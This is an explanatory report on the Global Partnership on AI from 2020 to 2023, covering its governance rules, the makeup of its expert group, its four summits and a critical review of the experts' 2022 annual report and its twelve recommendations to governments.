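# The expert plenaries and annual reports of the Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2023

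## The expert group and the rules for its plenary and annual report

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in June 2020 as a voluntary partnership of governments and independent experts who wanted AI to develop in line with human rights and democratic values. Its founding Members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. By the end of March 2024 it had 29 Members, according to the *Activity Report* (2025) of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that staffed part of the experts' work. A Council of government ministers took the decisions. The roughly 150 experts formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), which met in plenary at each year's summit. The group addressed its first annual report to the Members in November 2022 and its second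 a year later.

This arrangement lasted until 2024. That June, the Members' representatives approved a plan for an "integrated partnership" with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had hosted GPAI's secretariat from the start, and sent the plan to their ministers for a final decision (GPAI, 2024).

### Origins

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019. On 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. They expected AI to profoundly affect everyday life and wanted governments to be able to anticipate its effects and coordinate their responses. The group was to become a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That December, the two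 governments announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They were still recruiting other G7 countries in May 2019 (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). Macron used the name Global Partnership at a Paris forum in October 2019, and the partnership launched in June 2020.

The OECD's Recommendation on AI was the Members' formal common ground. Its first part sets out five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. The technology should bring broadly shared benefits, respect human rights and fairness, be open enough for the people it affects to understand and challenge its results, and work safely and securely throughout its life. The people and organisations behind a system should be accountable for how it works. The second part makes five recommendations to governments, which are to invest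 in research, foster the data and infrastructure that AI needs, shape policy that lets trustworthy systems reach the market, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally. The recommendation on policy also suggests that governments set up controlled environments for testing AI systems, which regulators call sandboxes.

GPAI copied all ten points word for word into an annex of its *Terms of Reference* (2022). Under those terms, a country had to endorse the points before it could join, and every expert had to commit to them. The Council could vote by a two-thirds majority to expel a Member that acted against them.

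### From an expert's proposal to the Council's approval

GPAI's experts did their projects in four working groups, which dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The responsible AI group's projects included, for example, the Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment (RAISE), which was about using AI for climate action and the protection of biodiversity.

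Each year the working groups proposed projects to the Steering Committee, which had six government representatives and six experts. The chair of the Council and the chair of the expert group co-chaired the committee. It combined the proposals into a single work plan, and could change a project only after consulting the group that had proposed it. The Executive Council, where officials from all the Members met three times a year, then decided whether to approve the plan.

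RAISE was one of nine continuing and eight new projects in the 2023 work plan that the experts presented to the Council at the Tokyo summit in November 2022. A year later the experts listed it among thirteen projects continuing from 2023 into 2024, so it had evidently been approved. Proposals could also start outside the working groups. For example, a project on the safety of generative AI grew out of an online exchange between experts and Members in May 2023 and belonged to the expert group as a whole.

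At least three experts led each approved project, and all of its leads had to agree to anything it published. The working group sent drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, and the full expert group reviewed the result before it went to the Council. Two expert support centres did the staff work. CEIMIA in Montreal supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre at Inria, the French computer science institute, supported the other two. The secretariat at the OECD served the Council and the Steering Committee and had no say in the substance of the experts' projects.

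Approval did not include funding. Members paid for the secretariat in equal shares, but only Canada and France provided the basic project budget. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), the experts explained that their new proposals needed funds beyond that budget and invited individual Members to "adopt" one.

### Two meanings of "plenary"

Early documents use "Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary" for both a body and a meeting. This confusion predates GPAI. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated draft fact sheet on the planned panel, describes the Plenary both as an annual conference and as a standing part of the organisation that carries out the work plan and "meets once a year to produce report".

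GPAI inherited both uses of "plenary", for an event and for a body. The plenary is clearly an event in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, which says that at the launch the two centres took on planning "the annual GPAI Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary", with Canada to host the first in December 2020. It is a body in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020), from the month before that event, where the organisation chart shows the Plenary as a box above the working groups.

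The Tokyo terms of reference gave the body and its meeting separate names. The body became the Multistakeholder Expert Group, and its meeting at the summit became the "plenary meeting". The disclaimer at the front of the 2023 report still uses the body's old name.

### The terms approved in Tokyo

The Council approved revised terms of reference on 22 November 2022. Under these terms, a Member could nominate up to three people as GPAI experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply directly with a curriculum vitae and a statement of interest. The Steering Committee made recommendations, and the Executive Council appointed the experts for renewable three-year terms. Experts did not have to be nationals of a Member, and GPAI did not pay them.

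The terms also capped the group's total size at six times the number of Members. The cap did not set a quota for each country. With 29 Members, it allowed 174 experts. Three nominees from every Member would have filled half of those places, which fits the instruction to balance nominees against people who had put themselves forward.

The experts elected their chair every year by majority vote. Candidates could come from science, industry, civil society, trade unions or international organisations, but not from governments. A chair could win re-election twice and so serve at most three years. The group had to meet in person at least once a year, during the summit, and Members could watch.

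As for the annual report, the terms required

- a synthesis of what the working groups and the expert group had done;
- an assessment of important developments and trends in AI;
- any practical recommendations on how to apply and adopt AI.

The experts also had to consider the Members' interests and propose themes for the next year's work. An editorial committee of the chair, the experts on the Steering Committee and the co-chairs of the working groups led the writing, with help from the support centres. Much of this was existing practice. An editorial committee of seventeen people, the chair and four members from each working group, wrote the report published that same month.

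The Tokyo text replaced the terms under which GPAI had started in 2020. The clearest account of the older terms is GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a public summary, not a legal text, updated a year before the Tokyo summit. Comparing the two shows several changes, most of which favoured governments. Experts and other non-government members had held six of the eleven seats on the Steering Committee; after Tokyo they held six of twelve, and one of the government seats went to an emerging or developing country. The Steering Committee had also established working groups and assessed countries that wanted to join. The Executive Council took over both tasks, while the committee could propose working groups and give its views on applicants. Experts had first been able to nominate themselves in 2021, for fifteen places.

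In 2021 GPAI already described the expert group's job as developing "annual reports and recommendations" from the results of its projects, and the French draft for the earlier panel contained the same idea. In GPAI's first year the working groups reported separately. The responsible AI group, for example, had to present a report to the plenary of December 2020, according to *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on responsible AI*. The first report by the whole expert group, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, came out only in November 2022. Baroness Joanna Shields, who chaired the group until the Tokyo summit, wrote in its foreword that the report "must become a yearly process".

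### What standing an annual report had

GPAI's mandate limited what the experts could usefully recommend. The terms confined GPAI to applying AI and putting the OECD principles into practice, rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy", and ruled out work on national defence. The experts therefore typically produced reports, tools and datasets. The limits also separated GPAI's work from that of the OECD, which had already written the principles and advised governments on AI policy. The OECD had a standing invitation to each working group so that the two would not duplicate work. In her foreword, however, Shields gave GPAI the role of upholding "global accountability" and setting standards for the use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the terms that the Council approved the same month.

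The other limit was that ministers only had to welcome and discuss the annual report, whereas they approved new Members, new support centres and the themes for the coming year. They could issue their own statements or recommendations based on the experts' work, and only then would the advice have become a position of governments. They did not have to do so, or even to answer a recommendation they disliked. Membership created no legally binding obligations. The French draft had been more ambitious and envisaged countries that would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions" of the panel. The GPAI terms of 2022 contain no such commitment.

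Since ministers did not approve the report, they had no formal power to remove a recommendation from it. Governments influenced the report earlier, when they appointed the experts and approved the themes and projects on which it drew. One part of the experts' advice, their suggestions for the coming year's themes, also had a fixed route to a decision. The Member next in line to chair the Council had to base its proposal for the themes on these suggestions, and the proposal went through the Executive Council to the ministers for approval.

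Both annual reports open with a disclaimer that they reflect "the personal opinions of the GPAI Experts involved" and not necessarily the views of the experts' employers, GPAI or its Members. It also states that GPAI is separate from the OECD. The terms required such a label on everything GPAI published, so that readers would know whose views they were reading. The disclaimer matters most for the recommendations, many of which begin "GPAI Members should consider", because they were addressed to the governments in the partnership, which had not agreed to them.

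### Who the experts were

In 2023 the group had 150 experts, and a third of them were women. GPAI broke them down by sector as follows.

| Sector | Share of experts | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 |
| Industry | 21% | 32 |
| Civil society | 8% | 12 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 |
| Government | 6% | 9 |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 |

GPAI's experts came from all the groups with a stake in its decisions, as the term "multistakeholder" usually suggests, but more than half were scientists, who outnumbered trade unionists by 28 to one. Workers' organisations supplied about three people, although one of the working groups dealt with the future of work. None of the seventeen members of the 2022 report's editorial committee had a trade union as their listed affiliation.

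The Steering Committee evened this out to some extent. Besides the expert group's chair, it had one seat each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations, so the three trade unionists had as many reserved seats as the 84 scientists. But whoever held the trade union seat had to represent the views of all the experts, not those of labour. Members of the whole expert group likewise served as individuals and did not speak for any organisation or country. A trade unionist brought workplace experience to GPAI but had no mandate to negotiate for workers, and a company's researcher could not commit the company to anything.

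The experts were also unevenly spread across countries, and they wrote in their 2023 report that more countries should be represented, "especially middle-low-income countries". The rules allowed experts from countries outside GPAI, but these experts had to give six to eight unpaid hours a month and, under the 2021 arrangements, find funding to travel to the summit.

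## The four plenaries, from Montreal to New Delhi

GPAI's experts held their plenary at its annual summit, which grew from an online conference in 2020 into a three-day public event in New Delhi in 2023. Speeches, timetables and ministers' declarations survive from these meetings, but there is much less record of what the experts said to one another, so it is hard to tell whether a plenary ever changed a project or a recommendation.

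### Montreal, 3–4 December 2020

The Montreal support centre hosted the first summit online. More than 200 experts took part, along with 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). A year later GPAI said the expert group had 100 to 150 people, so the 200 probably included outside specialists.

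The leaders who had started GPAI spoke on the first day. Trudeau (2020), in *Remarks by Prime Minister of Canada Justin Trudeau*, gave the example of BlueDot, a Toronto company that had used AI to identify and track the spread of COVID-19 early on. He warned that innovation could also create new problems "when left unchecked". Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, called innovation and trust inseparable. He told the experts that their work on biased algorithms and the misuse of data would help prevent mass surveillance, discrimination and disinformation. He also welcomed Italy, Japan and the United States to the Steering Committee, where they joined France and Canada.

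Shields opened the experts' plenary the next day. She had worked for Google, AOL and Facebook before she became Britain's minister for internet safety and security, and by 2020 she ran BenevolentAI, which uses AI to develop drugs. Shields (2020), in *Why This Matters*, argued that the technology industry had built the first digital revolution without safeguards. It had promised connection and equality, but "no one stopped to calculate the unintended consequences", and people ended up more divided. As a minister she had to deal with extremists and child abusers who exploited products she had helped to create. She said AI could heal those divisions or deepen them, and its mistakes would come faster and do more damage than human ones. She therefore argued that governments and experts should agree on frameworks and standards while the technology was still developing.

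The argument rests on a single historical case, though one that Shields had seen from the inside. The case is good evidence that waiting can do harm, but weaker evidence that early rules would have worked, because if nobody foresaw how people would misuse social media, the rules might have missed the same dangers. Shields did not address this objection, but she wanted more kinds of people involved. She called for data and a GPAI membership that represented the whole of society, and she quoted Christina Colclough, the trade union representative on the Steering Committee: "We have a right to be human." Her model for cooperation was WeProtect, an alliance against online child sexual abuse that she had founded and that 98 countries had joined.

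Shields did not say which frameworks she wanted or who should enforce them. She was more specific about medicine, where she thought AI could help find treatments for the thousands of diseases that had no effective one, which was also her company's business.

Each working group had written a report for the plenary, mostly about what to do next. The responsible AI group had hired The Future Society, a think tank, to catalogue existing projects and suggest new ones. In its *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020), the group planned up to five committees for the following year, on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and the governance of AI. The data governance group presented a framework covering technical, legal and institutional ways of managing data. Its *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) also drew on a study the group had commissioned from the University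 of Edinburgh and Trilateral Research, a consultancy. The study's recommendations included guidelines for sharing data across borders and research into the injustice that data practices can cause.

The subgroup on pandemic response, formed only in August 2020 as an offshoot of the responsible AI group, already had findings. Most of its 21 members were technical specialists who applied AI to medicine. GPAI explained in the subgroup's first publication that a quantitative evaluation of 84 AI tools, applications and platforms had produced a shortlist of the 36 most promising. The subgroup then examined what had helped and hindered these initiatives. Common obstacles were legal and ethical problems and access to data (GPAI, 2021). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of the subgroup's steering committee, chaired a discussion at the summit, according to CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential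 risk (*GPAI AI and Pandemic Response report and video*, 2020).

On its page about the summit, GPAI says that the experts reviewed the groups' progress and gave feedback to guide future work plans, but does not describe the feedback. Climate change, social media, drug discovery and data justice all became projects in 2021. The working groups had put these subjects in their reports before the plenary met, so this is not evidence that the plenary influenced the choice of projects.

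### Paris, 11–12 November 2021

A year later, Inria hosted the second summit, which people could attend in person or online. Eighteen countries and the European Union took part. The working groups had projects to present by then, and the experts reported on ten topics. The table is based on PwC Consulting's *令和3年度規制改革推進のための国際連携事業* (2022), a report on GPAI for Japan's economy ministry.

| Group | Topic | Result in 2021 |
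|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Climate change | Recommendations to governments on using AI for climate action and reducing its own harm |
| Responsible AI | Social media | Methods for testing how recommender systems affect users |
| Pandemic response | Drug discovery | Seven recommendations to governments |
| Pandemic response | Tools against pandemics | Catalogue of 66 initiatives and a shortlist of 11 |
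| Data governance | Data trusts | Case studies, a survey of practitioners and a review of the law |
| Data governance | Data justice | Preliminary guidance |
| Future of work | AI in the workplace | Further case studies and a way of classifying them |
| Future of work | Fair work | Unpublished draft principles |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Small businesses | Online portal to help them adopt AI |
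| Innovation and commercialisation | Intellectual property | Introductory guide |

In the social media project, the experts tried to turn a general worry into something governments could use. A recommender system chooses which posts a user sees. Researchers outside the company can observe what people see and do, but they cannot change the system, so they find correlations without establishing causes. The experts therefore proposed that governments work with companies on internal tests that would give different groups of users different versions of the system. Any difference in behaviour could then be attributed to the system. The experts also recognised that the public would have little reason to trust the results if no outsiders took part.

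At the same summit, Canada handed the chair of the Council to France, and the ministers chose Japan as the next chair. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, encouraged all Members to use the experts' proposals and recommendations, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). Six more countries were due to join in 2022.

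The experts' plenary was the last session before the close, from 16:30 to 17:45 on 12 November. ActuIA (2021), a French publication on AI, carried the programme in a sponsored article. The five speakers due to appear were

- Joanna Shields, the group's chair;
- Christina Colclough, founder of the Why Not Lab;
- Yuko Harayama, an executive director of the Japanese research institute RIKEN;
- Renaud Vedel, France's national coordinator for AI;
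- Jordan Zed, a director general in Canada's innovation department.

Two of the five speakers were government officials, so the plenary was partly an exchange between governments and experts. The five shared 75 minutes, so other experts must have had little time to contribute. They had better opportunities in the working group sessions, each of which had an hour on the programme. For example, ActuIA listed Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila among the speakers at the responsible AI session on the first day.

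### Tokyo, 21–22 November 2022

About 300 people attended the third summit at a Tokyo hotel and about 300 more took part online, according to *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a Japanese-language summary with a timetable from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The experts met in plenary from 13:00 to 15:00 on the first day. The Executive Council met immediately afterwards, and the ministers met the following morning.

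The working groups announced their results at the plenary, according to *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That year's work included ten principles for fair work with AI, which had been an internal draft at the time of the Paris summit. It also included recommendations on biodiversity and a set of papers on data justice, according to *令和４年度規制改革推進のための国際連携事業* (2023), a later report by 情報通信総合研究所 for the economy ministry. The experts had also finished their first joint annual report and the proposed work plan for 2023. Both went to the ministers within a day, so the plenary had almost no time to amend them.

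The summit's 21 side events, 12 of them under GPAI's own heading, gave individual experts more room. Yoshua Bengio organised one on drug discovery. Alison Gillwald, of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, organised another called "Can AI be rights-preserving, ethical and still unjust?" It dealt with how governments could build the working group's recommendations on data justice into their policies, according to Research ICT Africa's *Putting data justice into practice* (2022).

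Ayano Kunimitsu, a parliamentary vice-minister in the Japanese government, chaired the ministers' meeting. The ministers approved the new terms of reference and the 2023 work plan and budget. They admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, which brought GPAI to 29 Members. They also kept climate change, health and human rights as priority themes and added a fourth, the use of AI for a resilient society, which Japan had proposed.

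The ministers then adopted their first joint declaration, which GPAI (2022) published. Much of it reaffirms shared values or thanks partners. In the paragraph on the expert group, the ministers "welcome" the experts' contributions and their annual report but only "take note of" the recommendations, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. The declaration describes the recommendations as being "on ongoing AI trends and topics to be considered by GPAI", which fits advice about GPAI's own agenda better than advice about domestic policy.

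In the declaration, the ministers also encouraged Members to work closely with the experts so that governments and the wider AI community would be better aligned. They welcomed further contributions to GPAI's costs, including a proposed common fund for projects, but did not name a sum or a contributor.

Shields stepped down as chair at this summit after two years. In her foreword to the annual report, she asked governments to trust the experts and "let their knowledge and expertise guide us", and called for more members from the Global South. Inma Martínez, who advised governments and companies on AI and digital technology, succeeded her. Martínez had become a GPAI expert in 2021 and belonged to the working group on innovation and commercialisation.

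### New Delhi, 12–14 December 2023

Martínez was still chair when the experts next met. She had secured a second year without a contested vote shortly before the summit. In her opening letter to the 2023 annual report, she asked Members to tell the experts about particular AI problems that worried them. She proposed more open meetings like that year's Town Hall on generative AI, and a yearly workshop at which specialists from governments would test the experts' plans. She also hoped to start an AI academy. For 2024 she promised further projects on advanced AI and the launch of many that the experts had already started.

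It is unclear how the plenary received these ideas, and the experts' session in New Delhi is the hardest of the four to reconstruct. The whole summit had over 30 sessions and more than 22,000 participants, according to Singh in *GPAI New Delhi AI Declaration*. That is far more than the roughly 600 participants in Tokyo, but it indicates little about the plenary of a group with 150 members.

The ministers met on 13 December and unanimously adopted a second declaration, as the Indian news agency PTI reported in Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The text, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), is longer than the Tokyo declaration and focuses more on recent advances in AI. The ministers listed disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights among the risks, and gave GPAI a "pivotal role" in dealing with issues such as generative AI through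 applied projects. They made sustainable agriculture a new priority theme and supported India's plan, as chair for 2024, to widen access to computing power and data for AI research.

The ministers applauded the experts' contributions to GPAI's projects, but this time they did not mention the annual report or its recommendations. They also did not mention the work plan for the coming year, although they had in Tokyo.

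On one point, however, the ministers moved closer to the experts' position. Since 2022 the experts had been asking individual governments to adopt projects, which meant joining a project's steering group or helping to put its results into practice. In New Delhi the ministers committed themselves to "undertaking the adoption of relevant projects". The commitment was loose, since it applied "in line with country-specific contexts and priorities" and the ministers did not name any project or any government that would adopt one. It still went further than the Tokyo declaration, in which ministers had only encouraged Members to work with the experts.

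The ministers also praised efforts to bring Members and experts closer together, including an Innovation Workshop in Montreal that September. They credited India, the secretariat, the expert support centres and the Executive Council, but not the expert group. Martínez, by contrast, wrote in her letter that the workshop took place because the experts and the support centres "fought hard for it".

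## The 2022 report: four pillars and twelve recommendations

GPAI's experts wrote their first joint annual report by combining the work of four groups that had previously reported separately. The groups began collecting ideas for new projects in January 2022. According to GPAI's account of its year, the data governance group presented its proposals in June and spent its September meeting discussing what it wanted in the joint report. The editorial committee drew on all four groups' own reports.

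The report that GPAI published in November has three main parts: the experts' review of thirteen projects, their priorities for their own future work, and their twelve recommendations to governments. They arranged the priorities and recommendations under four pillars, which were meant to show what the working groups had in common. However, only the first recommendation is a joint one, and Shields's foreword traces each of the others to a single group.

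| Pillar | What governments should do or consider | Group behind it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1. Adopt projects from the 2023 work plan | All experts |
| Development goals | 2. Launch contests for responsible AI | Responsible AI |
| Development goals | 3. Develop tools to hold the AI community to the goals | Responsible AI |
| Affected communities | 4. Invest in institutions that hold and share data | Data governance |
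| Affected communities | 5. Give workers a say when companies introduce AI | Future of work |
| Technology and rights | 6. Take a broader view of data rights | Data governance |
| Technology and rights | 7. Encourage experiments with privacy-enhancing technologies | Data governance |
| Technology and rights | 8. Weigh formal regulation or industry guidelines | Innovation |
| Economic benefits | 9. Inform citizens about AI at work | Future of work |
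| Economic benefits | 10. Exchange strategies for AI at work with other countries | Future of work |
| Economic benefits | 11. Help small businesses adopt AI | Innovation |
| Economic benefits | 12. Offer training to the general public | Innovation |

### Development goals and affected communities

The first pillar covers using AI to advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims on matters such as poverty, health and climate that 193 countries adopted in 2015. The experts prioritized the environment, human rights and gender equality, health, and education. Their main projects here were RAISE and work on social media, drug discovery and pandemics.

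Recommendation 2 proposes "Grand Challenges", contests with a precise goal and a deadline. The experts modelled them on a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which entrants had to build a vehicle that could drive itself along a set route in under ten hours. A GPAI contest might require open data, partners from both richer and poorer countries, and results within 15 to 20 months. The experts thought a contest could cost from 250,000 to several million, but gave no currency.

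The report also suggested requiring contest entrants to demonstrate progress towards the UN goals. But according to recommendation 3, the tools for measuring AI's effect on those goals were still inadequate. Governments could fill the gap with indicators specific to AI or impact assessments for particular sectors, and favour companies that used them when awarding public contracts. It would have made sense to develop these tools before using them to judge a contest.

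Under the second pillar, the experts wanted people affected by AI to help decide how it is designed and used. One reason was that AI systems often make predictions about people based on the groups they belong to, so decisions about data can affect a whole community.

Recommendation 5 applies this to the workplace. Under it, governments should consider how to ensure "co-determination", meaning that workers share in decisions about AI. In the explanation, however, the experts wrote that employers must "inform and consult" workers, for example about how a system will affect hiring and firing. That is a weaker requirement, because an employer can consult workers and then ignore them. The experts did not say whether governments should guarantee co-determination or only consultation.

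### From data trusts to Lake Chad

Recommendation 4 grew out of two years of work on data trusts. In a data trust, people pool their data and independent trustees manage it for them, with a legal duty to act in their interests. The experts hoped that trusts would help because some organisations hoard data that could benefit the public, and some people withhold data because they fear how others will use it.

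In 2021 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, found strong interest in data trusts but no current examples. The data governance group wanted to change that, and at the Paris summit it hoped to move towards climate pilots, according to GPAI (2021).

The British government helped to pay for the next step. Between November 2021 and March 2022, the Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, worked with more than 50 organisations to design three possible trusts. GPAI's *Enabling Data Sharing for Social Benefit Through Data Trusts* describes the designs.

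- In London, cyclists would contribute data to influence the design of the city's cycling infrastructure.
- In India, small farmers would pool data and get advice better suited to their farms.
- In Peru, a trust would look after records of how climate change had displaced indigenous people, and would give displaced communities access to them.

The researchers asked whether each community had the motive, capacity and leadership to take part. They also asked whether anyone needed the data for a clearly defined purpose, whether local law and technology would allow a trust to control it, and who would pay. Only the London trust looked feasible. In India and Peru, the obstacles were partly cultural, technological and economic, but the law was a particular problem because a trust can only exercise data rights that people already have.

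Even the London trust was only a design. In March 2022 Connected by Data (2022), an organisation led by the working group's co-chair Jeni Tennison, noted that the forthcoming study raised doubts about what incentive people had to give their data to trusts and who the trustees would be. In November the working group was still inviting city authorities and others who wanted to build one to come forward.

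The group responded by looking beyond trusts to other data institutions, such as cooperatives, which can manage data without trustees of this kind. Under Recommendation 4, which reflects this change, governments should consider investing in "new and existing institutions", from national statistics offices to data trusts. The experts cited UK Biobank, a health research database that began with an investment in 2006, as an example of what long-term funding can achieve. They wanted data institutions to be financially sustainable and well governed, but did not suggest how much to invest or how to choose among them.

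The experts were also less candid in the annual report than in the working group's own report. They wrote that the project "demonstrates the feasibility and benefits of data institutions in real-world scenarios" but left out the difficulties in India and Peru, so a minister who read only the annual report would have thought the evidence stronger than it was.

For 2023 the group focused on the area around Lake Chad, where floods, droughts and conflicts between farmers and herders had displaced more than 3.2 million people. It planned to work with communities in Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon on a framework for exchanging data about migration. *Designing Trustworthy Data Institutions* (Mboa Nkoudou and Saouma, 2023), published in October 2023, reported on a much smaller project, a pilot study in Cameroon based on six interviews with people from local organisations.

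According to the interviews, local organisations collected the data, but international organisations and donors usually designed the questionnaires, provided the money and owned the databases. New institutions alone would not solve this problem. Language was another barrier, because the data collectors worked in French, which many local people did not speak. One interviewee warned that women could not speak freely in discussion groups with men.

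Six interviews cannot establish how common these problems are around the lake. Mboa Nkoudou and Saouma presented the study as a first step and left the framework for later. CEIMIA counted the map of the organisations involved and the list of obstacles as the project's immediate impact. The experts did not include the project in their 2024 work plan. Two years after the group had hoped for practical pilots, it had a plan for London and a map for Cameroon, but no working institution in either place.

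### Data rights and privacy-enhancing technologies

The third pillar is about steering new technologies towards the public interest and the protection of human rights. It includes short passages on foundation models and regulatory sandboxes, and recommendation 8, on whether governments should choose formal regulation or industry guidelines. The pillar's other two recommendations deal with data.

Recommendation 6 is based on data justice, which is about how groups appear in data and whether they benefit from its use. Privacy law, by contrast, mostly protects individuals. The experts asked governments to consider rights to benefit from data, to obtain and transfer it, to be properly represented in it and to take part in governing it. The right to representation can also mean a right to stay invisible. For example, speakers of a minority language may want an AI system to understand them, while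 a persecuted group may not want to appear in its data.

The data governance group had done much of this work with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and twelve partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries. It then condensed the results into a ten-page policy brief, which Research ICT Africa managed and produced with the Indian organisation IT for Change. The brief was much more specific than recommendation 6. For instance, it proposed that people who work through online platforms should own their ratings and reviews and be able to take them elsewhere, and it called for competition law that would stop dominant companies from hoarding data. In the annual report, the experts referred governments to the longer documents for these details.

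Recommendation 7 concerns privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of analysing or sharing data without revealing the personal or confidential information in it. The data governance group wanted to test them on a real problem and found more than 20 candidate projects by interviewing experts. Most failed at the first step because no particular organisation was responsible for them. It was easy to say that a project would suit "a hospital" or "a municipality", but much harder to name one that would take it on.

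Of the four remaining candidates, two were about planning cities and journeys, and one was about using smart cameras to monitor workplaces. The group chose the fourth, a model of how people's movements spread disease in a pandemic. It was the only candidate that already had an owner. Existing models used anonymous data about large numbers of people. The group wanted to add detailed data on individuals' movements, from sources such as mobile phones, shop payments and public transport, to show more accurately who might infect whom. This would be a demanding test of the privacy technology, which would have to allow the use of such data without exposing anyone's movements.

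Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, agreed to be the partner, but the experts were still deciding which data and models to use when they published recommendation 7. They wrote in the annual report that they were delivering demonstrations in health and sustainable cities, although the working group was still looking for a partner for the cities demonstration. The idea behind the recommendation was plausible but the experts had yet to test it, so it was fitting that they asked governments for more experiments rather than general adoption.

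### Access to the economic benefits

The fourth pillar is about sharing the gains from AI more widely, within and between countries. Recommendations 9 and 10 concern work. The experts wanted workers to know when an algorithm was making decisions about them, and to have training and impartial information about what AI can do. They also wanted countries to exchange experience and to involve young people, and gave the example of students who had interviewed companies for GPAI since 2021. The project had collected 140 cases of AI at work from more than 15 countries over three years.

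The experts had built an online portal that introduced small businesses to AI, assessed their readiness for it and matched them with suppliers that met certain standards. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore had tested it. Recommendation 11 nevertheless proposes only that governments consider "specific intervention programmes" and does not describe one. Recommendation 12 is slightly more concrete, proposing training for the general public as well as for postgraduates. It names Elements of AI, a free online course that governments could expand with the help of schools, libraries and public broadcasters.

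Some recommendations fit the pillars only loosely. For example, one priority of the fourth pillar is economic justice, by which the experts meant giving everyone the material basis for a dignified life. But the proposal that would do most for it, regulation to counter the concentration of data ownership, is in recommendation 6, under the third pillar.

### The request that governments adopt projects

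Recommendation 1 comes before the pillars. The experts asked each government to consider which projects from the 2023 work plan it would like to adopt and help steer or carry out. They also asked the Council and the Steering Committee to review and strengthen the relationship between experts and governments. They quoted Macron, who had told them in Paris that heads of government were "counting on" them and would then decide on common rules. The experts were probably dissatisfied with the governments' involvement, since they made this their main request.

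The experts' examples of good cooperation with governments also suggest that it was rare. GPAI had 25 Members before the Tokyo summit, but they named only two governments as partners in the four projects they listed. The United Kingdom had taken part in three, on data institutions, data justice and climate data for AI developers. Singapore was the partner for the fourth, on privacy-enhancing technologies.

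Both countries had contributed money on top of the seed funding from the Montreal centre. This money mattered because the base budget from Canada and France did not cover every project. All twelve new projects proposed for 2024, for example, needed extra funding. Relying on individual governments allowed a project to grow without every Member agreeing to pay for it, but it gave governments with money to spend more influence over which projects grew.

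It is unclear whether any other government followed the British and Singaporean example in 2023. In that year's annual report, GPAI wrote that the experts had "delivered 18 projects" but did not name a Member that had adopted one, and the experts repeated their request for the following year. Governments did show some interest, since 80 people from 18 countries attended the workshop for Members and experts in Montreal that September. But the organisers had to cancel its session on climate change because too few people wanted to join, although climate was one of the four priority themes the Members had chosen.

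### What counted as impact

In the review of projects, the experts defined "impact" as what a project had delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN goals. By this definition, a report on climate change had an impact because it was published and covered that subject, whether or not anyone acted on it. The definition is especially weak for the UN goals, because the experts had written in recommendation 3 that better tools were needed to measure AI's effect on those goals. The four countries' tests of the business portal are better evidence, since they at least show that someone outside the expert group used the result.

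There are also signs of haste. The experts announced nine continuing and eight new projects for 2023 but listed eighteen, ten of which continued earlier work. They left the pandemic project off the list, although they wrote elsewhere in the report that it would continue, and it did. The section on the future of work opens with a description of the responsible AI group, including its 64 experts, and two of the section's projects have identical objectives. These mistakes do not make the recommendations wrong, but the list of projects was the part of the report the Council had to decide on.

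A more serious weakness is that in ten of the twelve recommendations, all but 2 and 3, the experts ask governments only to "consider" something. In the summary at the front, they dropped the word from several of these, telling governments, for example, to "make strategic investments" in data institutions. This leaves some doubt about how firmly the experts meant their advice.

GPAI was a voluntary body that could not instruct its Members. They had very different laws and budgets, so a demand that suited one country might have been useless in another. The experts could still have given specific advice without making it binding. The brief on data justice, for example, specified which rights governments should protect, and governments remained free to ignore it. The experts could also have described a programme for small businesses or suggested what a data institution should cost.

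Outside observers had been unsure from the start how much influence GPAI would have. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for international cooperation written a month before the launch, found GPAI's mandate and political reception too unclear to predict whether it could become a widely accepted policymaking institution.

A more favourable view came from Japan, which chaired GPAI at the time of the Tokyo summit. *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査 最終報告書* (2023), a study by consultants at 情報通信総合研究所 for the economy ministry, called GPAI's work rich in both quality and quantity. The consultants also thought that international discussions of this kind were likely to produce de facto standards affecting Japanese companies. They translated the pillars and recommendations for the ministry, so the experts' advice reached officials in at least one government. But a Member had commissioned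 the study, and it praised what GPAI had produced, not what governments had done with it.

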